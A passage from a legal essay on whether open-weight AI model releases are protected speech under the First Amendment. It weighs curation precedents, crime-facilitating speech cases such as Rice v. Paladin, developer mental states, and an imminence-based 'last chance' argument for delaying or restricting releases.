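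Barthold's main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. A majority of the Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, and that this applies to the feeds of large platforms. Strictly, the passage was guidance, because the Court sent the cases back after finding that the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But Barthold is right that it was more than a casual remark, since a majority joined it to tell those courts how to proceed.

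*Moody* is difficult to extend from feeds to model weights. Someone who opens a feed sees the posts the platform chose, in the order it chose, whereas someone who downloads weights sees none of the training texts and usually cannot find out which ones were used. A developer that published its training collection would have a strong claim under *Moody*, but weights are a product made from that collection, and *Moody* does not address such products.

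Paradis answers the point about unreadability by arguing that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph. This refutes any general rule that speech must be legible without a machine. The comparison with photographs helps his case less, because software that decodes a photograph shows every viewer the picture the photographer took. A model's output depends on what the user types, and it includes things that nobody at the company has thought about, such as the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, an example from Salib and colleagues.

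Paradis concedes that models abstract far more than image files do and rarely convey one definite idea, but he argues that the law has never required a definite idea. The Supreme Court does protect music without words, but listeners hear the music, whereas a model's users see its outputs and not its weights. A nearer comparison might be a synthesiser whose maker tuned its sounds on thousands of recordings. The maker's taste would affect every note played on it, but selling it would still not be a performance.

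Paradis shows that a model can carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, and Chinese regulators audit training data because they want models to express approved ideas. A law that punished developers for a model's politics would surely be unconstitutional, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say the same of a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. But this argument does not help much against a rule that applies to any model able to design a pathogen, whatever its politics.

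Paradis's position also has some odd results. He limits it to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model has only the protection of scientific data, so a biological design tool, which may be the more dangerous release, would be easier to restrict than a chatbot. He also gives less protection to inference code, which people can read, than to weights, which they cannot.

### What courts have said about AI output

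The best-known ruling on model output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. A teenager killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

Courthouse News quotes the judge as writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The outlet's own summary is stronger, reporting that she had found that language models are not speech. According to the Free Speech Center, she limited her position to that stage of the case. She also ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The parties later settled, so the order remains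 one trial judge's provisional view.

Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised but did not answer in *Moody*. Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold thinks the question is a mistake, because people choose the training data, the objectives and the guardrails, and because courts cannot say how much choice is enough. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected parade organisers who let in nearly everyone and imposed no single theme.

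Barthold's case for protecting a model's output is much stronger than any case for protecting its weights, which he does not really argue for. People read what a chatbot writes, and its whole purpose is to produce words for them. An appeals court could accept this and still hold that the file behind the chatbot is not speech. Rozenshtein says video games already work this way. The government cannot ban the sale of a game, although nobody would call the game's object code an expression of ideas. The law protects what the player sees, and it protects the file only because the player needs it.

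### Four people who might claim the right

Besides asking what weights are, a court would want to know whose speech a restriction affects. At least four kinds of people could bring a free-speech claim.

The developer can make the claims about curation, which have the weaknesses already described. It may also publish weights to make a point, for example to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply to the act of publishing. But protesters must follow ordinary safety rules, so the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A separate issue is whether it matters that most developers are companies, many of them foreign.

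A redistributor, such as a site that hosts models or a person who shares a copy, made none of the choices that Paradis relies on, but that alone does not defeat a First Amendment claim. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller liable for every obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew about it. Such a rule would have led him to stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. A strict liability rule for model hosts would similarly reduce the public's access to lawful models. But the bookseller's defence depended on the public's right to the books, and a host has no comparable defence if the First Amendment does not cover weights at all.

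The user wants to run the model, perhaps to write a novel or a political leaflet. Salib and colleagues classify general AI systems as tools for expression, which receive some protection but less than speech itself. Rozenshtein adds that most people use models through a hosted service and do not need the weights. Some users may need them, however. A journalist may have good reason not to send confidential documents to a company's servers, and a satirist may find that every hosted model refuses to write the joke. These users would have a strong claim against a ban on all capable open-weight models, but a weak one against a ban on a single model when a dozen comparable ones were available to download.

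The First Amendment can protect people who want to read or study something, whether or not they write anything themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which people had to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling rested on the recipients' right to receive the material, so the Court did not need to rely on the foreign publisher's rights. Barthold argues that the same right covers text written by a machine. Even if he is right, a right to read a model's answers does not obviously include a right to possess the model, at least while the developer offers it as a hosted service. A scientist who wants to examine the weights has a more direct claim, but must first answer Kerr's padlock argument.

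Barthold relies on a line in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that facts are the starting point for much valuable speech, and Defense Distributed used the same case to argue that all information is speech. The Third Circuit refused to read it so broadly, because the Supreme Court had not needed to decide the point. It preferred a comparison with aeronautical charts, which the Ninth Circuit had described in 1991 as more like a compass than a book because pilots use them as technical tools. Weights resemble these charts more than they resemble *Peking Review*, the magazine in Lamont's mail.

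### What each answer would allow

If weights are not speech and no user or reader has a free-speech claim either, a release restriction is ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis. The government could then ban all models above a certain size without testing whether any of them was dangerous, and a developer who thought the evidence was poor would have to persuade the legislature rather than a court. A law banning models for the views they express would still fail, because its purpose would be to suppress those views.

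If publishing weights mixes expression with function, or if a restriction burdens people's tools for expression, courts would likely apply intermediate scrutiny under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card in protest. Under its test, the government must have the constitutional power to make the rule, the rule must serve an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and any incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to that interest.

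Courts would probably uphold most narrow release rules. They have accepted far smaller interests than preventing a biological attack, including preventing petty crime, and the government does not have to choose the least restrictive rule available. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, defending SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, compare such a rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They expect one to fail only in extreme cases, for example if officials rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it. That may be somewhat optimistic, because the Supreme Court has also said that the government must show that the harms it fears are real and not merely conjectural, which would be difficult for a ban based on size alone. If the feared harm is that people will read a model's answers, a developer can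 also cite *Holder* to argue that the government's interest is related to expression.

If weights are pure speech, as Paradis believes, strict scrutiny applies to laws on the size, development or dissemination of language models. A general size limit would almost certainly fail, because it would cover many harmless models. A restriction on one model that had given testers workable instructions for a pathogen would have a fair chance of surviving. Paradis notes that laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases, and he would leave the government free to regulate what AI systems do with a model. That alternative works for a hosted service, but not once the weights are public and anyone can run them.

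## Intent and knowledge in crime manuals and general-purpose models

If model weights are speech, they resemble an instruction manual more than a political leaflet. Lawyers call such material crime-facilitating speech because it gives people information or help they can use to commit crimes, without urging them to. American courts deciding whether a publisher is responsible for such help have relied heavily on what the publisher wanted or knew.

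### The murder manual

In 1983 the mail-order publisher Paladin brought out *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page book on how to kill people for money. James Perry ordered a copy in January 1992. In March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him because he wanted the $2 million that Trevor had received as compensation for an injury. The Fourth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), lists more than a dozen points on which Perry followed the book's advice, from how to find a client to how to get rid of the rifle.

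The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin sought a First Amendment ruling before trial and, for the purposes of that motion, conceded that it had marketed the book to attract criminals, that it had known and intended that criminals would use it to plan murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry, although it had known nothing of his plans. The relatives conceded that Paladin also aimed to sell to novelists, police officers and people who merely fantasise about crime. The trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*, the incitement test, because the book taught readers how to murder but did not incite them to do it.

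The Fourth Circuit reversed. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects the "mere abstract teaching" that violence is justified, and that the trial judge had overlooked the word "abstract". Explaining to a criminal how to commit a crime is a way of aiding it, and courts had long convicted people whose help consisted of words. Luttig cited a man who sold drug-making instructions by post, speakers who taught audiences to file false tax returns, and defendants who distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets. He also adopted the Justice Department's view that imminence matters only when the government restricts advocacy. Selling the book to anyone who ordered it did not help Paladin, since the drug instructions had also gone to countless strangers.

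The Fourth Circuit's murder-for-hire ruling in *Rice* depends on the publisher's purpose, which is not a factor in intermediate scrutiny. Paradis is therefore mistaken in describing the ruling as one of several in which appeals courts applied intermediate scrutiny to instructions.

Paladin's concession about purpose therefore considerably limits how widely the case applies. Luttig wrote that the First Amendment may in some contexts bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse information. The judges did not have to decide this because Paladin had admitted intent. They said a jury could have found intent even without the admission, based on the book's declared purpose, its enthusiastic treatment of murder, the way Paladin advertised it and its lack of any believable lawful use. A general-purpose model has none of these features. *Hit Man* is also an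 imperfect example of pure instruction, because it repeatedly encouraged readers to go through with the killing.

The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, but copies still circulated. The Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech* reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh told a Harvard audience that a Google search found about eight copies online.

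### The federal law on bomb-making information

Congress has legislated on one kind of crime manual. Title 18, section 842(p) of the United States Code creates two offences, with different mental states, for teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons.

- **Intent.** The person distributes the information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The audience can be the whole world.
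- **Knowledge.** The person gives the information to someone while knowing that this particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The giver need not want the crime to happen.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joseph Biden made an earlier, broader proposal to punish anyone who shared bomb-making information knowing that it "will likely be used" for certain crimes. Under that wording, a publisher who sold a bomb manual to the general public might have been guilty simply because a few buyers were bound to misuse it. In 1996 Congress ordered the Department of Justice to study the issue, and the department warned in 1997 that the First Amendment would substantially constrain any indiscriminate ban on bomb-making information. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* reports that the legislation took three Congresses to pass, partly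 because of these concerns. Under the version that passed in 1999, the publisher's knowledge must concern a particular recipient.

A developer that publishes a capable model is unlikely to commit either offence, because it does not want a bombing and does not know who is downloading the file. The knowledge offence is a greater risk for companies that run hosted services. If employees at such a company read a user's conversations, learned that the user was planning a biological attack and let the model keep helping, they might well be guilty. A developer that publishes weights never sees the conversations, so it does not learn of such plans. The rule makes sense for a person handing over a recipe, but when applied to models it is hardest on the companies that can watch for misuse and stop it.

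### Volokh's exceptions

The fullest academic treatment of the problem is Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2004), which noted that the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted it. Volokh collected cases that lawyers usually discuss separately, such as bomb recipes, articles about gaps in security systems and the publication of abortion providers' names. He proposed one rule for all of them, under which the law would generally protect crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions.

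Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading* summarises the first exception as covering information given to a few people when the speaker knows they will probably use it to commit a crime or avoid punishment. This is close to the knowledge offence in section 842(p), which Volokh, in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, describes as dealing with information given to individuals. The second exception covers speech with virtually no lawful uses. The third covers speech that can cause extraordinarily serious harm, even if it has lawful uses and the speaker addresses the general public.

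Volokh doubts that intent is a good dividing line. If two people publish the same bomb recipe, one hoping for explosions and the other indifferent to them, their readers get the same help. Publishers almost never admit their intent as Paladin did, so a jury would have to guess at it, and might well base its guess on the publisher's politics.

The exception for extraordinary harm matters most for open weights because it can apply to a well-meaning developer whose model has thousands of good uses. It is also the easiest exception to abuse. In *Does My Academic's Heart Good*, a post on his blog, Volokh (2005) quotes fellow law professor Steven Gey, who observed that how well the rule protects speech depends on how narrow courts keep its exceptions. Gey added that Volokh is himself cautious about how to define the threshold of harm.

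### What a developer intends and knows

Criminal lawyers usually rank mental states, from most to least blameworthy, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. For publications, knowledge needs to be divided in two, because knowing that a particular buyer is a murderer is very different from knowing that some buyers will be.

A developer acts with purpose if it publishes a model to help criminals. Developers of general-purpose models publish to win customers, gain a reputation, advance research or weaken a competitor. Some may care little about misuse, but indifference does not count as purpose. A separate difficulty is explaining how a company can have a purpose at all.

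A developer might learn after a release that a certain group is using its model, as DeepSeek presumably did when CrowdStrike publicised attacks in 14 countries. By then the group has the weights, and the developer cannot cut it off. Even a company that can cut off a known misuser may not be liable for failing to do so. Record companies repeatedly notified the internet provider Cox that particular subscribers were downloading music illegally. Cox kept serving them, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not liable.

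The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that, under the majority's reasoning, liability for contributing to someone else's infringement requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Both tests come from older cases. In 1984 the Court protected the makers of a video recorder because people could use it for many lawful purposes. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had courted former users of Napster, a service known for piracy. On this reasoning, a general-purpose model looks like the video recorder unless its developer advertises it to hackers.

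Anyone who publishes a popular model can be nearly sure that some users will misuse it. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the majority in *Cox* held that "merely providing a service to the general public" with that kind of knowledge does not make a company liable. The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, but they had given it no special treatment and had no real connection with the attack. The justices unanimously held that failing to remove the group was not culpable participation.

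Courts have good reason to be wary of statistical knowledge. It grows with the number of users, so a rule based on it would be strictest on the most popular products, whether or not they were the most dangerous. A spreadsheet program certainly helps more criminals than an obscure model that can design a pathogen. The Court in *Taamneh* left room for a different result where a company sells a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that the sale itself amounts to aiding an attack. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company sold a country doctor more morphine than any honest practice could need. A model with a grave enough capability might count as dangerous wares, but its developer, unlike the drug company, does not know who its customers are.

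*Taamneh* and *Cox* do not limit what Congress may do about models, since neither is a First Amendment ruling. *Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism statute, and *Cox* applies a copyright doctrine that judges developed. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could rewrite the copyright rule.

A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. The Supreme Court adopted this standard for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and the Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The justices held 7–2 that the state had to prove he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his messages as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an objective test would make cautious people avoid lawful speech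 for fear of breaking the law, while requiring proof of purpose would let too many threats go unpunished. She wrote that incitement needs a stricter rule because it is so close to political dissent.

*Counterman* suggests that the Constitution does not always require purpose, even for words. Publishing weights is also very different from political dissent, and that difference favours the lower standard of recklessness. But Counterman's recklessness concerned how someone would understand his messages, whereas a developer's would concern what a stranger might do months later. Models also usually have great value, while threats have little.

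A developer could be reckless if it finds a danger while testing a model and releases the model without doing anything about it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. OpenAI accepted that the release could add some biological capability, so it knew of a risk. It also knew that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, and a court would have to consider this before calling the risk unjustifiable.

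Zhang complains that developers seldom specify which attackers they are testing against. He proposes that they write down the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing. This record would be strong evidence of what a developer knew, so if liability depended on awareness, the developer's lawyers might advise against writing it, or against testing at all.

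A developer is negligent if it fails to notice a risk that a reasonable developer would have noticed. This standard removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer that skipped an obvious test is in no better position than one that ran it and ignored the result. But applying it requires deciding what a reasonable developer does, and there is no settled practice yet. Paskov and colleagues examined open-weight model families against four evaluation standards, and most met none of them.

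### Three kinds of release

The table applies these mental states to three releases, judging each developer by what it knew on the day it published.

| Mental state | Model trained for a harmful task | General model with a known dangerous capability | General model whose capability came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Likely, if the training and marketing point to crime | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
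| Knowledge of a particular misuser | Only if the developer deals with buyers directly | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Near certainty of some misuse | Yes | Yes, if many people use it | Yes, but not of the misuse that mattered |
| Recklessness | Likely | Depends on precautions, benefits and existing alternatives | Only if the developer chose not to look |
| Negligence | Likely | Depends on the same things | Depends on whether reasonable testing would have found it |

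A model trained for a harmful task is the closest equivalent to *Hit Man*, but the training alone may not prove what its developer intended. Security companies, for example, train models to break into networks because clients pay them to find weaknesses before attackers do. A court would have to look at how the developer described and sold the model, as the judges did with Paladin's catalogue. The easy case is a publisher who trains a model on stolen passwords and scam messages and advertises it to fraudsters. Existing law can probably deal with that publisher, provided the police can identify them.

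The intent requirement works worst in the most important case, a general-purpose model with a known dangerous capability. A developer might publish a model because it believes in open science, even though its own tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer has no criminal purpose under *Rice* and knows of no particular terrorist under section 842(p), so only a recklessness or negligence standard can cover its conduct.

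If a dangerous capability is discovered only after release, the developer may not be to blame. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even a careful developer can therefore miss a dangerous capability. Its position changes once it finds out, however, because every later download from its own page is a new act of distribution, which it now carries out knowingly. It cannot recall the old copies, but it can stop supplying new ones and warn the people who would have to defend against an attack.

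### Intent or a duty of care

Some of these results support dropping the intent requirement and instead requiring developers to take reasonable care before a release. The harm from a pathogen does not depend on the motives of whoever helped make it, and a developer who later discovers a problem cannot correct copies of a model that others have already downloaded. There is some precedent in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), where a federal appeals court upheld damages against a magazine for negligently printing a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The relatives in *Rice* also sued for negligence, and the Fourth Circuit left those claims for the trial court. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of the most expensive models.

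The precedent is weaker than it looks because the magazine was liable only because the danger was obvious from the advertisement itself, and advertisements get less First Amendment protection than other speech. Courts have usually refused to impose a duty of care on publishers of information. In the 1991 case in which it compared aeronautical charts to compasses, the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a guide to wild mushrooms had no duty to check the book, although two people who had relied on it needed liver transplants.

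The main objection is that a duty of care would discourage open research. A university group with a small budget cannot pay for expert testing or insure itself against a lawsuit over a stranger's crime, so it may simply not publish. A large company can do both, and would face fewer competitors. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster will also tend to think it was foreseeable. A rule against negligent facilitation could even extend into ordinary publishing. The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog Volokh founded, gives the example of a news story that names a witness, which may help a criminal find and kill that person.

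This objection is much stronger against a general duty to prevent misuse than against a narrow one. A duty limited to catastrophic harms and highly capable models would not cover most university releases, and a legislature could protect any developer that had run a specified set of tests. Specifying the tests would also address the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care means, at least until the tests went out of date. Some good research would still go unpublished, including work on how dangerous models behave, for which outside researchers most need the weights.

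Much of the disagreement comes from treating punishment and prevention as one question. The developer's state of mind matters a great deal in deciding whether the developer deserves prison, and the two offences in section 842(p) are a sensible limit on criminal punishment. It matters less in deciding whether the developer should pay damages, for which recklessness, including a deliberate refusal to test, seems a reasonable minimum. It hardly matters to a regulator deciding whether a model should go online, because the regulator is not accusing anyone, and a model that would help a novice make a pathogen is equally dangerous if everyone at the company means well.

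## Imminence when a release cannot be undone

A regulator may have good evidence that a model could help criminals but no sign that a crime will happen soon. The incitement test would then bar a restriction on the model's release, since after *Hess* the state cannot punish even a call for lawbreaking at some indefinite time. The timing of any misuse of model weights is nearly always indefinite, because somebody must first download the file, adapt it and find a target, which may take weeks or years. If imminence means only closeness in time, hardly any release restriction could meet the requirement. Whether that is a good result depends on why the law requires imminence.

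### Two purposes of imminence

Imminence is partly a matter of evidence, because a harm that is about to happen is easier to prove than one that somebody predicts. *On "Clear and Present Danger"* (Kendrick, 2019) traces Holmes's phrase to his theory of attempted crimes, under which a person was guilty only if he meant to commit the crime and came close to doing it. Pouring petrol through a letterbox, for example, is stronger evidence that someone will start a fire than buying petrol is.

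Imminence can also show that nothing milder than suppression will still work, which was Brandeis's reason for requiring it in *Whitney*. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), a picketing case, when it said that a state could restrict peaceful and truthful discussion of public matters only where there was no opportunity to test the ideas in public debate.

For most speech, when harm is imminent, the danger is evident and there is no time to argue. John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. Kendrick points out that even in Mill's example the police may not arrive in time, so a government that waits for a clear and present danger can do "too little too late".

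Green (2019), in *Digitizing Brandenburg*, would call a harm imminent when it is ready to happen, however long it takes. Green notes that the word's Latin root has to do with overhanging, and something that overhangs will fall sooner or later. Some courts have come close to this view. In 1979 a California court found imminence where a man had offered a reward for killing or maiming a Nazi at an event five weeks away, and in 1995 a Montana trial court wrote that imminent harm means "a result that is highly predictable".

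Green's version of imminence still serves as evidence that harm is likely, but it no longer limits suppression to harms that cannot be prevented in other ways. If banks could block a highly predictable wave of fraud, Brandeis would have seen no need to suppress anything. Green also admits that the change would be radical, and a Montana trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

### The last chance to prevent the harm

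A government can wait to restrict a hosted model because an order can still take effect after people have started using it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. No order could do that to weights that people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of the file on the day of release, even though the first misuse may be a year away.

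This suggests an adapted requirement, which rests on the following argument.

- The law requires imminence in order to screen out imaginary harms, and to stop the state from suppressing anything while a gentler remedy would work.
- Closeness in time is only one kind of evidence that a harm is real. Tests of the model, and knowledge of who wants to misuse it, are evidence too.
- Whether a gentler remedy would work depends on when the last effective chance to prevent the harm falls. The date of the harm itself does not matter.
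- Nobody can recall released weights, and for some harms nothing that anyone does after the release would be enough.
- For those harms, the last effective chance is the day of release, so a government may act then even though the harm is far off.

A distant harm can justify a restriction, but only if the last effective chance to prevent it is close. A government that relies on this last-chance condition has to name the harm, show which defences would exist after a release, and show why they would be inadequate. That inadequacy is the hardest part to prove, and it is true of only some capabilities.

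Mark and Scher offer some support by observing that American governments usually regulate after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They warn that regulating AI after a disaster may be too late. They are thinking mainly of systems that escape human control, but the comparison also applies to misuse. Regulators could make later flights safer because the airlines still had their aircraft and had to follow new rules, whereas a developer does not control the copies of its model that others have downloaded.

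A court has acted on something like the last-chance condition at least once. In 1979, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. No reader could have built such a bomb quickly, but publication was the last point at which the government could keep the information from spreading. Abrams (2019) uses the case in *The First Amendment and the Imminence of Harm* to ask how present a danger must be, but reaches no firm answer. The precedent is weak because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, and no higher court reviewed the order. The judge also had to find the "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm that classic prior restraints require.

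### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

The highest American authority for preventing harm without proof of imminence is the Supreme Court's decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The case concerned a federal statute that made it a crime, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison, to knowingly give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a group that the Secretary of State had listed as a foreign terrorist organisation. Several people and organisations wanted to teach the PKK, a listed group, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. They sued because they feared prosecution.

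The teachers lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the PKK might negotiate to buy time for new attacks, that it might spend relief money on violence, and that outside help makes such a group look legitimate, which brings in recruits and funds. He called the statute "a preventive measure" that punishes aid because it makes attacks more likely. He also wrote that a government trying to prevent "imminent harms" need not prove every connection in its evidence, but the Court did not require the government to show that any attack was near, or that the teachers wanted one.

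Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that *Brandenburg* protects even the advocacy of crime unless the crime is imminent, and that these plaintiffs were teaching lawful politics. He found no evidence of how the PKK would turn lessons about UN petitions into violence. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had "no natural stopping place", because almost anything said in a group's favour helps to legitimise it.

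The ruling's scope is disputed. Heins (2013), in *Political Speech in the 21st Century*, contrasts it with the Communist Party cases of the 1960s, in which the Court protected people who joined the party without sharing its illegal aims. Roberts wrote that the leading Communist Party case concerned only membership, while this one concerned help. He also limited the ruling to support given to a listed foreign group in coordination with it or under its direction. The Court did not suggest that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists.

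A developer that posts weights on a public site is not coordinating with anyone, so the ruling as written does not cover the release, though its reasoning might. Breyer remarked that independent advocacy probably gives a group more legitimacy than coordinated advocacy does, which makes the line between them look arbitrary. The same could be said of models, since a terrorist group that downloads a public model gets the same tool it would have got from the developer in person. Still, a lawyer defending a release restriction should rely on *Holder* only for the proposition that the Constitution does not always require imminence when speech gives somebody a skill. The statute applied to a short list of named groups that could challenge their listing in court, and a restriction on publishing to everybody has no similar limits.

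### Objections to the last-chance condition

Irreversibility alone does not meet the last-chance condition, because the last chance to stop a publication is seldom the last chance to prevent the harm. If it did, the condition would cover every newspaper, since printing cannot be undone either. After a party prints a leaflet urging men to resist the draft, its opponents can argue against it and the police can arrest anyone who uses force. The teaching in *Dennis* would not have met the condition, although Vinson's statement that the government need not wait for the plotters' signal sounds like a last-chance argument. The government could still have watched the Communist leaders and arrested them if they had begun to collect weapons.

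This answer seems right for most books and most models. If a model writes convincing scam messages, for instance, banks and email providers can still do a lot to stop the scams. But some publications other than weights would meet the condition, including a good recipe for a hydrogen bomb and perhaps the details of an experiment that makes a virus more deadly. A legislature that adopted the condition for models should expect requests to extend it to scientific papers, and would need a separate reason to refuse them.

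A more damaging objection is that predictions of distant harm are guesswork, which officials skew in their own favour. Learned Hand complained in a letter that judges share the public's "herd instinct", and that a danger which seems immediate today may seem remote a year later. Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, asks why American regulators may usually act when benefits exceed costs but must wait for likely, imminent lawbreaking when they regulate speech. One defence he considers for the stricter speech rule is that officials are biased when they weigh costs and benefits. He thinks the danger test's benefits probably exceeded its costs in the United States from 1960 to 2001, but is less sure that they do today, especially for terrorist recruitment. Blackman (2015), in *Sunstein & Posner Moving Censorship from "Off the Wall" to "On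 the Wall"*, complained that proposals to loosen the test make censorship respectable.

*Dennis* is a reason to take the objection seriously. *The Clear and Present Dangers of the Clear and Present Danger Test* also supports it, warning that a loose danger test lets judges uphold bans when the stakes seem high, even without convincing evidence that the harm would occur. Supporters of release restrictions can reply that a model, unlike a crowd, can be kept in a laboratory while experts measure what it can do. That is a real advantage, but the measurements do not show what strangers will do with the model six months later.

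The objection is therefore partly right. Distant harms may still justify a restriction, but the last-chance condition cannot replace proof of likelihood. The government should have to prove likelihood separately, without the deference that Roberts gave to officials' "informed judgment" in *Holder*. Mark and Scher, who favour strong regulation, concede that no clear precedent supports a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

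Critics can rightly point to the defences that remain after a release. Software companies repair flaws, police investigate, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences. Khawam thinks that export controls can still help after weights are public, if governments apply them at the right points. The condition already allows for this, because a release is not the last effective chance if something later would work. The later defence must already exist and be strong enough. A bill to require DNA screening does not count, because it does not stop anybody from placing an order today.

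The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. If an equally capable model is already public, the last chance to control the capability has passed, and restricting the next model achieves little. How much a release adds to what is already available is a question of likelihood, and answering it requires evidence about particular models.

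### A ninety-day delay and a permanent ban

The last-chance condition also limits how long a restriction should last. If the government restricts a release because a defence is not ready, the reason for the restriction ends when the defence is ready.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders who have the model need 90 days to find the important flaws, write repairs and get people to install them. Attackers who have the weights need 20 days to adapt the model and start breaking in. If the developer releases the weights to everyone on day 0, attackers are ready on day 20 but the repairs are not installed until day 90, so computers are exposed for 70 days. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

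A delay helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime. If the developer keeps the model to itself for 90 days, attackers and defenders both start on day 90, and the exposure is still 70 days. If the developer gives software companies private access on day 0 and releases the weights on day 90, the repairs are finished 20 days before the first attackers are ready. A 70-day delay would have been just enough, so the other 20 days are a margin for error.

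| Policy | Defenders start | Attackers get weights | Attackers ready | Repairs finished | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 20 | Day 90 | 70 |
| 90-day delay, no early access | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 110 | Day 180 | 70 |
| 90-day delay, early access for defenders | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 110 | Day 90 | 0 |
| Same delay, but a rival releases an equal model on day 40 | Day 0 | Day 40 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 |
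| Permanent ban, early access for defenders | Day 0 | Never | Never | Day 90 | 0 |

For flaws that defenders repair, a permanent ban offers no more protection than a 90-day delay with early access. It does offer more for machines that nobody repairs, such as an old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business. A ban is not needed to protect software written after day 90, because companies can run the model on new code before they sell it. If the unrepaired machines include parts of the power grid, the 90-day estimate was too short and the delay should be longer.

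The ban also has greater drawbacks. Some defenders need weights on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack of July 2026. A ban also binds only the developers a government can reach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models may be quarters rather than years. The ban stops protecting anyone once a foreign rival closes that gap.

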